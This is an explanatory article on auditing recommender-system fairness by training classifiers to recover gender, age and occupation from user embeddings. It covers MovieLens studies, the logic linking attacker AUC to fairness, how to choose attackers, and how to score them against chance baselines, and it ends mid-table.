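# Auditing fairness by training attackers to recover protected attributes from learned representations

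## What the audit does and why a lower score is read as fairer

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and which films to suggest to someone. Many of these models first turn their data on a person into a list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding, and then compute a decision from it. A fairness audit can examine either the decisions or the representations. To audit the representations, auditors train a separate classifier, called an attacker, to predict a protected attribute from them. A protected attribute is a personal trait, such as gender, age or ethnicity, that should not improperly influence a decision. If the attacker does little better than guessing, the auditors count the model as fair on that attribute. The practice is common in research on recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or products for each user.

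### How a vector comes to carry gender

MovieLens-1M is a public dataset of 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 users gave to about 3,700 films. The simplest kind of recommender gives every user a vector of, say, 50 numbers and every film a vector of the same length. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the films a user watched score higher than the films the user didn't watch. The user's vector is the representation, and the model is never given the user's gender.

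The user vectors still contain information about gender. Training moves each user's vector towards the vectors of the films they watched, so two users who watched many of the same films end up with similar vectors. If women in the dataset watch certain films more often than men do, their vectors will, on average, move towards those films' vectors and away from the men's vectors.

Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, trained a standard recommender on MovieLens without any demographic data, then trained a classifier to predict gender and age from the finished user vectors. It got gender right for 77.8% of users, only 6.1 percentage points better than always answering "male" (71.7%). For age, in seven brackets, accuracy was 44.9%, against 34.7% for always naming the largest bracket. They also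 proved that a recommender must leak a trait if the uncertainty left after its predictions is smaller than the information the trait alone gives about what people watch. For a trait that explains little of anyone's taste, only a nearly perfect recommender would meet this condition, so the measured accuracies are better evidence of leakage than the proof.

The clues to gender in a viewing history are often crude. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (Xin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to infer users' gender from the films they had watched. The model classified one user as a woman because of *Cinderella*, *My Fair Lady* and *Titanic*, and another as a man because of *Blade* and *Men in Black*. A majority vote over several such inferences was right for 76% of MovieLens users.

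So a model can still discriminate by gender after the gender column is deleted. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting the attribute ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other features that can predict it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour overcharges them, even if it never recorded anyone's race.

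### The terms

An attacker is a classifier that an auditor trains after the model's training has ended. It takes in a user's vector and outputs, for example, the probability that the user is a woman. A discriminator makes the same kind of prediction but is trained together with the model, which learns to make that prediction fail. For example, training might penalize a film recommender whenever its discriminator correctly identifies women. Auditors often train several attackers, called an attacker ensemble, perhaps with one for gender and one for age, and read the results together. Leakage is how well a classifier can predict the attribute from the representation, as with the 77.8% for gender above.

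The fairness definitions concern the model's output. $A$ is the protected attribute, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ is the model's decision.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives a given decision at the same rate, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$. A bank that approves 40% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants satisfies it. Recommendation parity, the counterpart for recommenders, holds when the lists that different groups receive do not differ systematically, so that *Titanic* is recommended as often to men as to women.

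Equalized odds requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups among people with the same true outcome: $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)$ for each $y$. Among applicants who would repay, the bank approves the same share of men and women, and likewise among those who would default. If men and women default at different rates, a bank that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity, as Hardt and colleagues point out.

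Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which applies to individuals. It requires that a person's result would have the same distribution if their protected attribute had been different and everything the attribute causes had changed with it. *Towards Personalized Fairness based on Causal Notion* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of college admission, where reversing an applicant's gender should not change the decision if grades, recommendation letters and anything else that does not depend on gender stay the same.

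### One audit from start to finish

Li and colleagues wanted a recommender that let users choose which of their traits it should disregard. They used the MovieLens-1M dataset and worked with gender, age (in 13 groups) and occupation (in 21). They added filters to each of four existing recommenders. A filter is a small neural network that takes in a user's vector and returns an altered vector of the same length. They trained the filters against discriminators, so the altered vectors should have lost the chosen trait while keeping enough about the user's taste to recommend films.

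The audit began once that training was over. Li and colleagues trained one new attacker for each attribute, a seven-layer neural network with the same structure and capacity as the discriminator. It learned to predict the user's true gender, age group or occupation from the filtered vector. They trained it on 80% of the 6,040 users and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 1,200 people. They scored it by AUC, the chance that an attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. They ran the same test on the unfiltered vectors for comparison.

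The table gives the AUCs for two of the four recommenders, probabilistic matrix factorization (PMF) and a neural variant, deep matrix factorization (DMF). "Separate" means one filter for each combination of traits a user might choose. "Combined" means one filter per trait, with the outputs merged.

| Recommender | Attribute | Unfiltered | Separate filters | Combined filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
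| PMF | Gender | 0.7697 | 0.5389 | 0.5532 |
| PMF | Age | 0.8428 | 0.5560 | 0.5951 |
| PMF | Occupation | 0.6024 | 0.5289 | 0.5396 |
| DMF | Gender | 0.7049 | 0.6073 | 0.5000 |
| DMF | Age | 0.7238 | 0.5670 | 0.5297 |
| DMF | Occupation | 0.5710 | 0.5289 | 0.5120 |

Given a random woman and a random man from the test users, the first attacker correctly told them apart 77% of the time before filtering and 54% after. Filtering reduced recommendation accuracy only slightly. For a third recommender, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in the top five fell from 64.7% to 63.1% with a separate gender filter.

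Li and colleagues held that an AUC of about 0.5 meets the counterfactual fairness requirement, and they described the filtered results overall as "around 0.5". They set no cut-off, and "around 0.5" is a loose description of results that include 0.6073. Their definition of a fair recommender concerns the list of films a user receives, but their fairness results are all attacker AUCs computed from vectors.

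### From a failed attack to a fair model

The bridge from vectors to lists is an argument, and it goes like this:

1. An attacker trained on most of the users does no better than guessing on the rest.
2. So no attacker could do better.
3. So the vector $z$ carries no information about the attribute. Men's vectors and women's vectors follow the same distribution, or in symbols the mutual information $I(z;A)$ is zero.
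4. So nothing computed from the vector alone can depend on the attribute statistically: for any function $f$, $I(f(z);A) \le I(z;A) = 0$.
5. So the model's scores, and the recommendations it derives from them, follow the same distribution for men and for women.

Step 4 is a theorem, the data-processing inequality, which Resheff and colleagues apply to recommenders in the same way. For example, suppose the system recommends *Titanic* whenever a user's vector falls in a certain region. If women's and men's vectors have the same distribution and 30% of the women's vectors lie in that region, then 30% of the men's do too. The same holds for every other film and every other rule.

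Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagine a button that tells a film site to ignore the user's gender. To comply, the site would have to make every one of its scores independent of gender, and there may be millions of scores. The audit is attractive because it checks the user's vector instead of each score. If each score depends on the user only through that vector, and the vector is independent of gender, then every score is too, and demographic parity follows.

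The other steps need testing. Step 2 generalizes from the one attacker in step 1 to all possible attackers. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained text representations until their discriminator failed, then recovered the demographic traits with different classifiers. An attacker can also fail regardless of what the vectors contain. For example, one that gives every user the same score gets an AUC of exactly 0.5.

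Step 4 also depends on the word "alone". Recommenders commonly leave out items the user has already interacted with, as *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) does in its experiments. The final list then depends directly on the user's viewing history, and viewing histories differ by gender, so men and women could receive different lists even if the vectors contained no information about gender.

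Establishing counterfactual fairness requires a causal argument in addition to the result of step 5. The five steps compare groups as they are, while Li and colleagues draw a conclusion about what would happen to one person if that person's gender were different.

Most attacker scores are low but not at chance, and the argument covers only zero leakage. It gives no reason to think that a model with a gender AUC of 0.65 treats people more equally than one with 0.75, because either model might encode gender without using it. Yet researchers use the scores to rank models in this way. Vassøy and colleagues call the supposed link between attacker scores and recommendation parity an implicit assumption, and set out to test it.

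### Where the practice came from

The attacker was first used in training. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted a representation of census records that would help predict whether a person earns over $50,000 without revealing the person's gender. They trained an adversary (a discriminator, in the terms above) to predict gender, and used its success as an "adaptive measure of dependence" that the model was trained to reduce. But they judged fairness by the final classifier's decisions, using the gap between the shares of men and women it marked as high earners.

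Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) did the same in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. They worked at Google and had in mind products that rarely have a user's race or age on record. Again predicting income, they found a gap of 19 percentage points between men and women without an adversary, and showed that training one on as few as 500 people of known gender was often enough to shrink such gaps. They also noticed that training the adversary on both high and low earners pushes the model towards demographic parity, while training it only on high earners pushes the model towards equal treatment within that group, which is one half of equalized odds.

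To measure bias, Bose and Hamilton froze the finished model, trained a new classifier on its vectors as the attacker, and reported that its AUC for predicting gender on MovieLens fell from 0.712 to 0.532. They called this score a "proxy" for bias and checked it against the model's predicted ratings. For each film, they took the difference between the average ratings predicted for men and for women, and the average of these differences also fell sharply. Two years later, Li and colleagues cited this protocol and also used attackers, but did not report a check against the model's outputs.

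The 2023 survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* gives neutral representations their own category, partly because so many methods aim for them, and argues that neutral vectors should lead to neutral recommendations. Xin and colleagues write in 2025 that "lower AUC values indicate better fairness". Attacker AUC is the only fairness measure in their main comparison with ten rival methods, and their own method lowers it from 0.7163 to 0.5974 on MovieLens. They also report demographic parity and equal opportunity for the recommended lists in a separate, shorter evaluation.

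### Leakage as a privacy harm

*RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers to study attribute inference attacks rather than to audit fairness. In these attacks, an outsider obtains user vectors and infers gender, sexual orientation or political views from them. The outsider collects some users who have disclosed the trait, trains a classifier on their vectors and applies it to everyone else. This is technically the same procedure as the audit described above, but used with bad intentions.

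Here leakage is itself the harm. Once a stranger has correctly inferred a user's politics, the user has been harmed whatever films they are shown. Interpreting an attacker score as a measure of privacy therefore requires only the assumption that outsiders can access the vectors, while interpreting it as a measure of fairness requires all five steps.

Papers often pursue privacy and fairness together. Edwards and Storkey treat them as two related problems and use the same method to remove text from photographs of faces. Resheff and colleagues write chiefly about privacy and add a note on fairness. But a system can achieve either one without the other. A film site could recommend the same films to men and women at the same rates even if every vector revealed the user's gender. A job site could keep its vectors private and still show women fewer of the well-paid jobs.

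## Choosing the data and building the set of attackers

Before training any attacker, an auditor must decide which vectors to test, how to code the attribute, where to get the labels, and which people to hold out for testing. Published audits differ on all of these, which is one reason their scores are hard to compare.

### Which vector to attack

An auditor can infer from a failed attack that recommendations are fair only if the tested vector contains all the information about the person that the decision uses. A fairness audit should therefore attack the last vector that all this information passes through. In a recommender that multiplies user vectors by film vectors, that is the user vector after any filtering. In a neural network that scores loan applicants, it is the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the network computes its final score.

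Each layer of a simple network computes its output only from the layer before, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more information about gender than that layer does. If an attacker recovers gender from the last layer, every earlier layer contains that information too. But an early layer may also contain information about gender that later layers discard, so a high score there does not show that gender reaches the decision. Early layers matter more for privacy, if outsiders could access them.

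Some audits attack the average of the vectors of the items a user chose, as well as the user's own vector. *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on MicroLens, a short-video dataset with 5,936 users. The table gives the attackers' AUCs for gender.

| Recommender | User's own vector | Average of video vectors |
|---|---|---|
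| No fairness training | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| Fairness training on user vectors only | 0.639 | 0.775 |
| Fairness training on user and video vectors | 0.560 | 0.505 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a fair recommender must remove gender from both the user vectors and the averaged vectors of the videos each user watched. That requirement is too strict for a recommender that scores each video by multiplying its vector by the user's. The video vectors are the same for everyone, so they cannot encode one person's gender. The gender information in the average comes from which videos the user watched. A preliminary test by Chen and colleagues supports this. They used general-purpose networks, with no recommender involved, to produce numerical descriptions of posters, plots and trailer sound, then averaged these over the films each user had watched. Attackers could predict gender from the averages,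 and did better when the averages covered more films. The average is the right target when a recommender builds its user vectors by averaging the vectors of watched videos.

Some models add random noise to the vector. Vassøy, Langseth and Kille (2023), in *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders*, used networks that compress a user's list of films into a short vector and reconstruct the list from it. The networks compute a mean and a spread for each number in the vector, and the site can use the means or draw a random vector around them. In one of their models, attackers reached an AUC of 0.651 for gender from the means and 0.595 from random draws. An auditor should test whichever version the live system uses. But someone who collects many draws for the same user can average them to get close to the means, so the lower figure may understate the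 leakage.

### Coding the attribute and finding labels

MovieLens records age in seven brackets. Li and colleagues first reported 13 age groups, but the revised version of their paper, *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), reports seven with the same AUCs, so the 13 was probably a mistake. Chen and colleagues also used seven, while Vassøy and colleagues used two, with a threshold at 35.

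Attackers' scores are not comparable when the protected attribute is coded differently. On MovieLens, always guessing the largest age group is right for about 35% of users when age is split into seven brackets, but for about 76% when it is split into two groups.

AUC compares two groups at a time, so Li and colleagues compute it for every pair of groups and take the average. Seven age brackets make 21 pairs. Suppose an attacker can tell the youngest bracket from the oldest perfectly but does no better than guessing on the other 20 pairs. Its average AUC is (1 + 20 × 0.5) / 21 = 0.524, which looks like almost no leakage. Auditors should check the AUC for each pair as well as the average.

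Using two broad groups avoids the averaging but hides differences within each group. Finer groups contain fewer people. The 21 MovieLens occupations, for example, have an average of 58 users each in a test set of about 1,200. In a dataset of 1,231 insurance customers, Li and colleagues merged the rarer classes of marital status and occupation, leaving three classes for each attribute. The auditor should choose the groups based on the harm the audit is about, before seeing any scores.

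Labels usually come from what users reported about themselves at signup. Vassøy and colleagues dropped everyone without a usable gender or age label. They kept only "male" and "female" because they found the other gender entries too inconsistent to form a group. Their results therefore don't cover the people they left out.

An auditor without such records might infer the labels, for example from first names. Mistakes in the labels then pull the score towards 0.5. Suppose a quarter of the people labelled as women are men and a quarter of those labelled as men are women, with the mistakes unrelated to the vectors. Take an attacker whose true AUC is 0.75, and pick one person from each labelled group:

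- In 56.25% of pairs both labels are right, and the attacker ranks the pair correctly 75% of the time.
- In 6.25% both are wrong, and the attacker's ranking agrees with the labels 25% of the time.
- In 37.5% both people have the same gender, and the ranking agrees with the labels half the time.

The measured AUC is 0.5625 × 0.75 + 0.0625 × 0.25 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is only half as far above chance as the true AUC of 0.75. Labels inferred from viewing histories, like those in the experiment by Xin and colleagues, can also make the measured AUC too high. If a language model labels everyone who watched *Titanic* a woman, an attacker can learn to predict that label from the vectors more easily than it could predict the user's real gender.

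### What an outside auditor needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) divides access to a model into levels. At the first level, the auditor sees only the model's decisions. The second adds the raw scores behind those decisions, the third adds the last hidden layer, and each further level adds one earlier layer. An attacker audit needs at least the last hidden layer. Companies resist giving this access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data.

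An auditor interested only in group fairness may not need access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and used a neural network to estimate each one's demographic parity gap. More queries and a larger network improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The classifiers had only five input features, so the finding may not carry over to a large recommender. Still, it suggests asking for more data on decisions before pressing for access to hidden layers.

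For an attacker audit, the auditor also needs the labels and a list of the people whose data trained the model. If the company worries about privacy, it can run the auditor's code on its own machines. Either way, the auditor should check that the vectors are the ones the live system uses, for instance by recomputing some recommendations from them. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated developers who answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and catching them depended on access to hidden layers.

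### Testing on people the model has never seen

Many published audits test the attacker on users who were left out of its training data but included in the model's. Li and colleagues drew both the training and test users for their attackers from the MovieLens users they had trained the filters on. Chen and colleagues split each user's viewing record between training and testing, so their model's training data also included every user.

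This matters because the fairness training uses the known users' genders. Suppose that training adjusts Anna's vector until the discriminator can no longer classify her as a woman. The adjustment may work only for Anna. If another woman joins the site after training, her vector won't have been adjusted and may reveal her gender. An audit that tests only users whose genders were used in training would miss this.

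Vassøy and colleagues (2026) argue that the near-perfect AUCs reported for datasets like MovieLens have two explanations. Either the model had already been trained on the test users, or the attacker had overfitted, memorizing its training users and guessing on everyone else. They base this on experience, not on an experiment that scored one model on both users it was trained on and new users.

Their own results fit the argument. In the 2023 study, Vassøy and colleagues used separate users for training, validation and testing. Without fairness training, attackers reached AUCs of 0.804 for gender and 0.859 for age. The best fairness method lowered these to 0.652 and 0.629, and the best model in the 2026 paper reached about 0.6. Li and colleagues reported gender AUCs of about 0.54 for some filtered models with known users. They also used different recommenders, so known users may explain only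 part of the gap.

A recommender built on a variational autoencoder can compute a vector for anyone who supplies a list of films. Matrix factorization learns a separate vector for each user, so a new user has none. The auditor can fit one to the new user's ratings while keeping the film vectors fixed, then pass it through the filter.

The attackers should also train on new users, because a model may give them systematically different vectors from those it gives users it was trained on. Holding back these users leaves many fewer people to train the model on. If the auditor holds back 2,000 MovieLens users and tests on 400 of them, the standard error of a gender AUC near chance is about 0.03. With 1,200 test users, it is about 0.018.

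If the site mostly serves existing users, the auditor should report a score for them as well as one for new users, since a low score for existing users is weak evidence of a low score for new ones.

### Three things called an ensemble

Papers and auditors may use "ensemble", or "set of attackers", for three different arrangements.

Li and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each protected attribute. Each score measures how well an attacker recovers one attribute, so averaging the scores makes no sense. An average would obscure the fact that a model hides gender but reveals age. The auditor may also need an attacker for a combination of attributes, such as women over 50, because a model can hide gender among users as a whole and still reveal it within one age group.

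An audit can train several attackers to recover the same attribute and use the result of the best one. The attackers differ in architecture (the kind of classifier) or in random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training).

Chen and colleagues used several discriminators during training, with one set for user vectors and another for item vectors. The training is meant to make these discriminators fail, so their failure cannot also serve as the audit.

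Different architectures matter because each can miss patterns that another finds. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers that always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with each number equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both groups. A linear attacker, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers, gets an AUC of 0.5 whatever weights it uses, while an attacker that multiplies them gets 1.0.

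Seeds usually matter less, but they can reverse a close ranking. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, predicted words' parts of speech from two layers of ELMo, a language model. The first layer was more accurate with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second was more accurate with another (97.48% against 97.38%).

### Training and choosing the attackers

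For a single attribute, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the held-back people into training, validation and test groups, with about the same share of women in each. Keep all records of one person in the same group.
2. Train four kinds of attacker on the training group: a linear one, such as logistic regression; a kernel one, which judges a person by their similarity to people in the training group; a tree-based one, which asks a series of questions like "is the third number above 0.2?"; and a small neural network. Try several settings and seeds for each.
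3. Compute every attacker's AUC on the validation group and choose the highest.
4. Run the chosen attacker once on the test group. Report that AUC, its standard error and the number of attackers tried.
5. Repeat the procedure on vectors from the model without fairness training, to check that the attackers can find gender where it is plainly present.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same scheme to study language models. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen sizes and settings, picked the one that did best on validation data, and reported its result on test data.

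Attackers that pass step 5 may still miss a faint signal, so the auditor can test them by planting one. If the vectors of men and women otherwise follow the same bell-shaped distribution, moving every woman's vector by 0.36 standard deviations in the same direction should give a good attacker an AUC of about 0.60. If the best attacker gets only 0.52 on the altered vectors, a score of 0.52 on the real ones does not rule out a signal of that strength.

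### Why the strongest attacker counts

The purpose of the audit is to estimate how well anyone could recover the protected attribute. If one attacker reaches an AUC of 0.71 on people it wasn't trained on, recovery at that level is possible, even if every other attacker does worse. Each attacker's AUC is therefore a lower bound on what is recoverable, and the best attacker gives the highest lower bound.

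Suppose five attackers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.71. Their average is 0.564. If the auditor adds five useless attackers that score 0.50, the average falls to 0.532, although the vectors have not changed. A company could make any model look fairer this way. Averaging the attackers' predictions instead of their scores is harmless, because the combined predictor is one more attacker.

Pimentel and colleagues put the same point in terms of information. The information that the vector $z$ carries about the attribute $A$ is

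$$I(z;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid z) \ \ge\ H(A) - H_q(A \mid z).$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about a person's gender before seeing the vector, and $H(A \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal attacker. The cross-entropy $H_q(A \mid z)$ is what remains for the actual attacker $q$, and it is never smaller than $H(A \mid z)$. A better attacker brings the bound closer to the true value.

In MovieLens, 28.3% of users are women, so $H(A)$ is 0.86 bits. If a linear attacker leaves 0.80 bits of uncertainty, the vector carries at least 0.06 bits about gender. If a tree-based attacker leaves 0.72 bits, the vector carries at least 0.14 bits. Both lower bounds are valid, but the higher one is more informative for the auditor.

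For the same reason, Vassøy and colleagues advise trusting whichever attacker gives the highest AUC, whatever its complexity. In their experience, neural attackers often overfit and do worse than logistic regression.

A measured score is only an estimate, however, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. An auditor who picks the best attacker on the test group can therefore find leakage in a model that has none. For example, if five independent attackers are all truly at chance and each test AUC has a standard error of 0.018, the best test AUC averages 0.5 + 1.163 × 0.018 ≈ 0.521, because the highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one reaches 0.53 is about 22%, compared with 5% for a single attacker. With 50 attackers, the best averages 0.540.

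Choosing the attacker on the validation group avoids this inflation. The attacker that scores best there may have been lucky, but its luck does not carry over to the different people in the test group, so its test AUC averages 0.5 if there is nothing to find. When attackers are chosen on the test group, the inflation is smaller for real attackers than for independent ones, because attackers trained on the same people tend to make the same mistakes, but it does not disappear. The auditor should also use the validation group to decide which end of an attacker's scores means "woman". Some audits decide this after seeing the test result, turning an AUC of 0.48 into 0.52, and that alone raises the average AUC of a single attacker at chance to 0.514.

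### How powerful an attacker should be

Linguists have argued over whether a classifier can be too powerful for this kind of test. They call the classifier a probe and use it to find out, for example, whether a language model's vectors encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, so that its success would be little evidence of what the vectors encode.

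Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommended checking selectivity when choosing a probe, which favours simpler ones.

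Pimentel and colleagues replied that a probe can only learn the task from information in the vectors, so the best probe is always the right one. They added that choosing probes by selectivity rewards them for being bad at memorizing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem when its probe was the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Control tasks are still used, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, recommends them.

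For an audit, Pimentel and colleagues have the better argument, because the aim is to learn whether the attribute can be recovered at all. If a complicated attacker recovers gender for people it has never seen, their vectors contain information about gender, and rejecting the attacker for low selectivity would hide that leak.

Memorization is also a smaller danger here than in tasks that label words, where the same words appear in training and test sentences and memorizing their labels helps. In a film audit, each person has one vector and appears in either the training set or the test set, so if every user were given a random gender, no attacker could beat chance on new users. The danger returns when a person has several photos or texts in the data, so the split has to be by person.

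Random labels can still help catch errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels, retrained the probe and repeated this ten times. An auditor can do the same with gender labels. If the AUCs on shuffled labels average clearly above 0.5, the audit has an error. For example, the auditor may have picked the best of several attackers by its score on the test group.

Shuffling labels within groups helps the developer find where leakage comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels among a language model's internal states at the same position in its reasoning, to test whether probes were detecting more than the position. In a film audit, shuffling gender within each age bracket would show how well an attacker can guess gender from age alone, which is still leakage.

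Voita and Titov proposed a measure that also reflects how much effort an attacker needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have everyone's vectors, but only Alice knows the genders, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch at one bit per person. Both then train the same attacker on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new batch. The total number of bits sent is the description length, which is short if the attacker learns from few examples.

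In one of their experiments, a probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, which suggests that the vectors encode random labels better than real ones. But the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and description length in none. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also uses description length to study demographic information in text classifiers.

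In an invented example with 4,800 MovieLens users, Alice sends the genders of the first 300 using one bit each. The table shows how many bits per person she needs for each later batch with two recommenders.

| Users already sent | Size of next batch | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0.75 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 600 | 600 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
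| 2,400 | 2,400 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The totals are 3,465 bits for A and 3,708 for B. An audit that trained its attackers on 2,400 people would find that A and B leak gender equally. But someone who knows the gender of only 600 users can already use A to infer the gender of others, while they could infer almost nothing from B. Description length is therefore a useful addition to the strongest attacker's score, especially where privacy is the concern, but not a replacement for it.

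The amount of training data also matters because an audit measures how hard it is for a real attacker, with limited data, to recover a protected attribute. Pimentel and colleagues point out that if a model gives every sentence different vectors, an ideal probe could identify the sentence from its vectors and so recover everything the sentence contains. Similarly, if a recommender gives every viewing history a different vector, even after filtering, an ideal attacker with unlimited data could recover gender from the vector as well as from the history itself. Filtering can still make the task much harder for a real attacker with a few thousand examples.

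Real probes fall well short of the ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from the language model BERT, which reflect a word's context, with simpler vectors that depend only on the word. In theory, the BERT vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they also identify the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, the best of 50 probes extracted slightly less from them. In Turkish, even with almost 38,000 training words, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech using BERT vectors, compared with 0.23 using the simpler ones. MovieLens has far fewer users than that, so an audit report should state how many people the attackers trained on. A low score means only that these attackers failed with that much data.

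## Scoring the attackers with F1, AUC and a chance baseline

Suppose an auditor tests a gender attacker on a fifth of the MovieLens users, 1,208 people who were not in its training data. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,331 men and 1,709 women in the full dataset, so a representative fifth has 866 men and 342 women. The attacker labels 300 people as women and is right about 150 of them. It has learned something about gender, because a random 300 users would include only about 85 women. Yet its accuracy is 71.7%, the same as if it had labeled everyone a man.

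### The scores

F1 starts from three counts for each class. For women, the true positives (TP) are the women whom the attacker labels as women, the false positives (FP) are the men whom it labels as women, and the false negatives (FN) are the women whom it misses. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the people the attacker labels as women who are women, here 150/300 = 0.50. Recall is the share of all the women that the attacker correctly labels, here 150/342 = 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. F1 is 0.467 for women and, by the same calculation, 0.807 for men.

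Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class scores, 0.637 here, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Weighted F1 also averages the class scores, but weights each by the size of its class. Micro-F1 adds up the counts for all classes, then applies the formula once.

When each person has exactly one class and the attacker gives exactly one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy. If the attacker places a 30-year-old in the 18–24 bracket, that is a false positive for 18–24 and a false negative for 25–34. Every wrong answer likewise adds one false positive and one false negative, and every right answer adds one true positive. With $C$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, micro-F1 is $2C/(2C+W+W)=C/(C+W)$, which is the accuracy.

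Balanced accuracy is the average recall across the classes. The example attacker correctly identifies 43.9% of the women and 82.7% of the men, so its balanced accuracy is 0.633.

AUC is calculated from the attacker's scores instead of its labels. It is the probability that a random woman scores higher than a random man, with a tie counting as half. If the attacker outputs only "woman" or "man", everyone with the same label ties, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. If it outputs probabilities, AUC also reflects how it ranks people with the same label.

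The table compares the example attacker with one that always predicts "man". The last column gives the best expected score possible from knowing the share of women but not the vectors.

| Score | Always "man" | 300 labelled as women, 150 correctly | Best without the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro-F1 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| F1 for men | 0.835 | 0.807 | 0.835 |
| F1 for women | 0 | 0.467 | 0.441 |
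| Macro-F1 | 0.418 | 0.637 | 0.500 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.633 | 0.500 |

Labelling every user a woman gives an F1 for women of 0.441, so a score of 0.44 is no evidence of leakage. Labelling a random 28.3% of users as women gives a macro-F1 of 0.5. A rise in macro-F1 from 0.418 to 0.5 may therefore mean only that the attacker has started assigning labels at random.

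AUC and balanced accuracy are easier to interpret because their baseline for two groups is 0.5, whatever the groups' sizes. With more classes, the baseline for balanced accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses AUC for gender because about 70% of the users in its datasets are men. It uses micro-F1 for age and occupation, as do Chen and colleagues. Readers of either paper need to know the size of the largest class, because micro-F1 depends on it.

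### Age and occupation in a published audit

The largest of the seven MovieLens age brackets is 25–34, with 2,096 of the 6,040 users (34.7%). The largest of the 21 occupations is college or graduate student, with 759 users (12.6%). An attacker can reach a micro-F1 of about 0.347 for age and 0.126 for occupation by predicting the largest class for every user.

Chen and colleagues also tested their fairness method, FMMRec, on MovieLens. They applied it to LATTICE, a recommender that uses films' posters, plots and trailer sound along with viewing records. They trained attackers on 80% of the users and tested them on the other 20%. The AUC for predicting gender from users' own vectors fell from 0.7397 to 0.5224.

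To compare the scores for age and occupation, a reader can rescale each one by its baseline $b$:

$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{F_1-b}{1-b}.$$

The result is the share of the constant attacker's mistakes that the real attacker avoids, so it is 0 for an attacker that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. The constant attacker, which guesses the 25–34 bracket for every user, is wrong for 65.3% of them. Before filtering, the real attacker was wrong for 49.75%, so it avoided 24% of those mistakes.

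| Vector | Attribute | F1 before | F1 after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own | Age | 0.5025 | 0.3576 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
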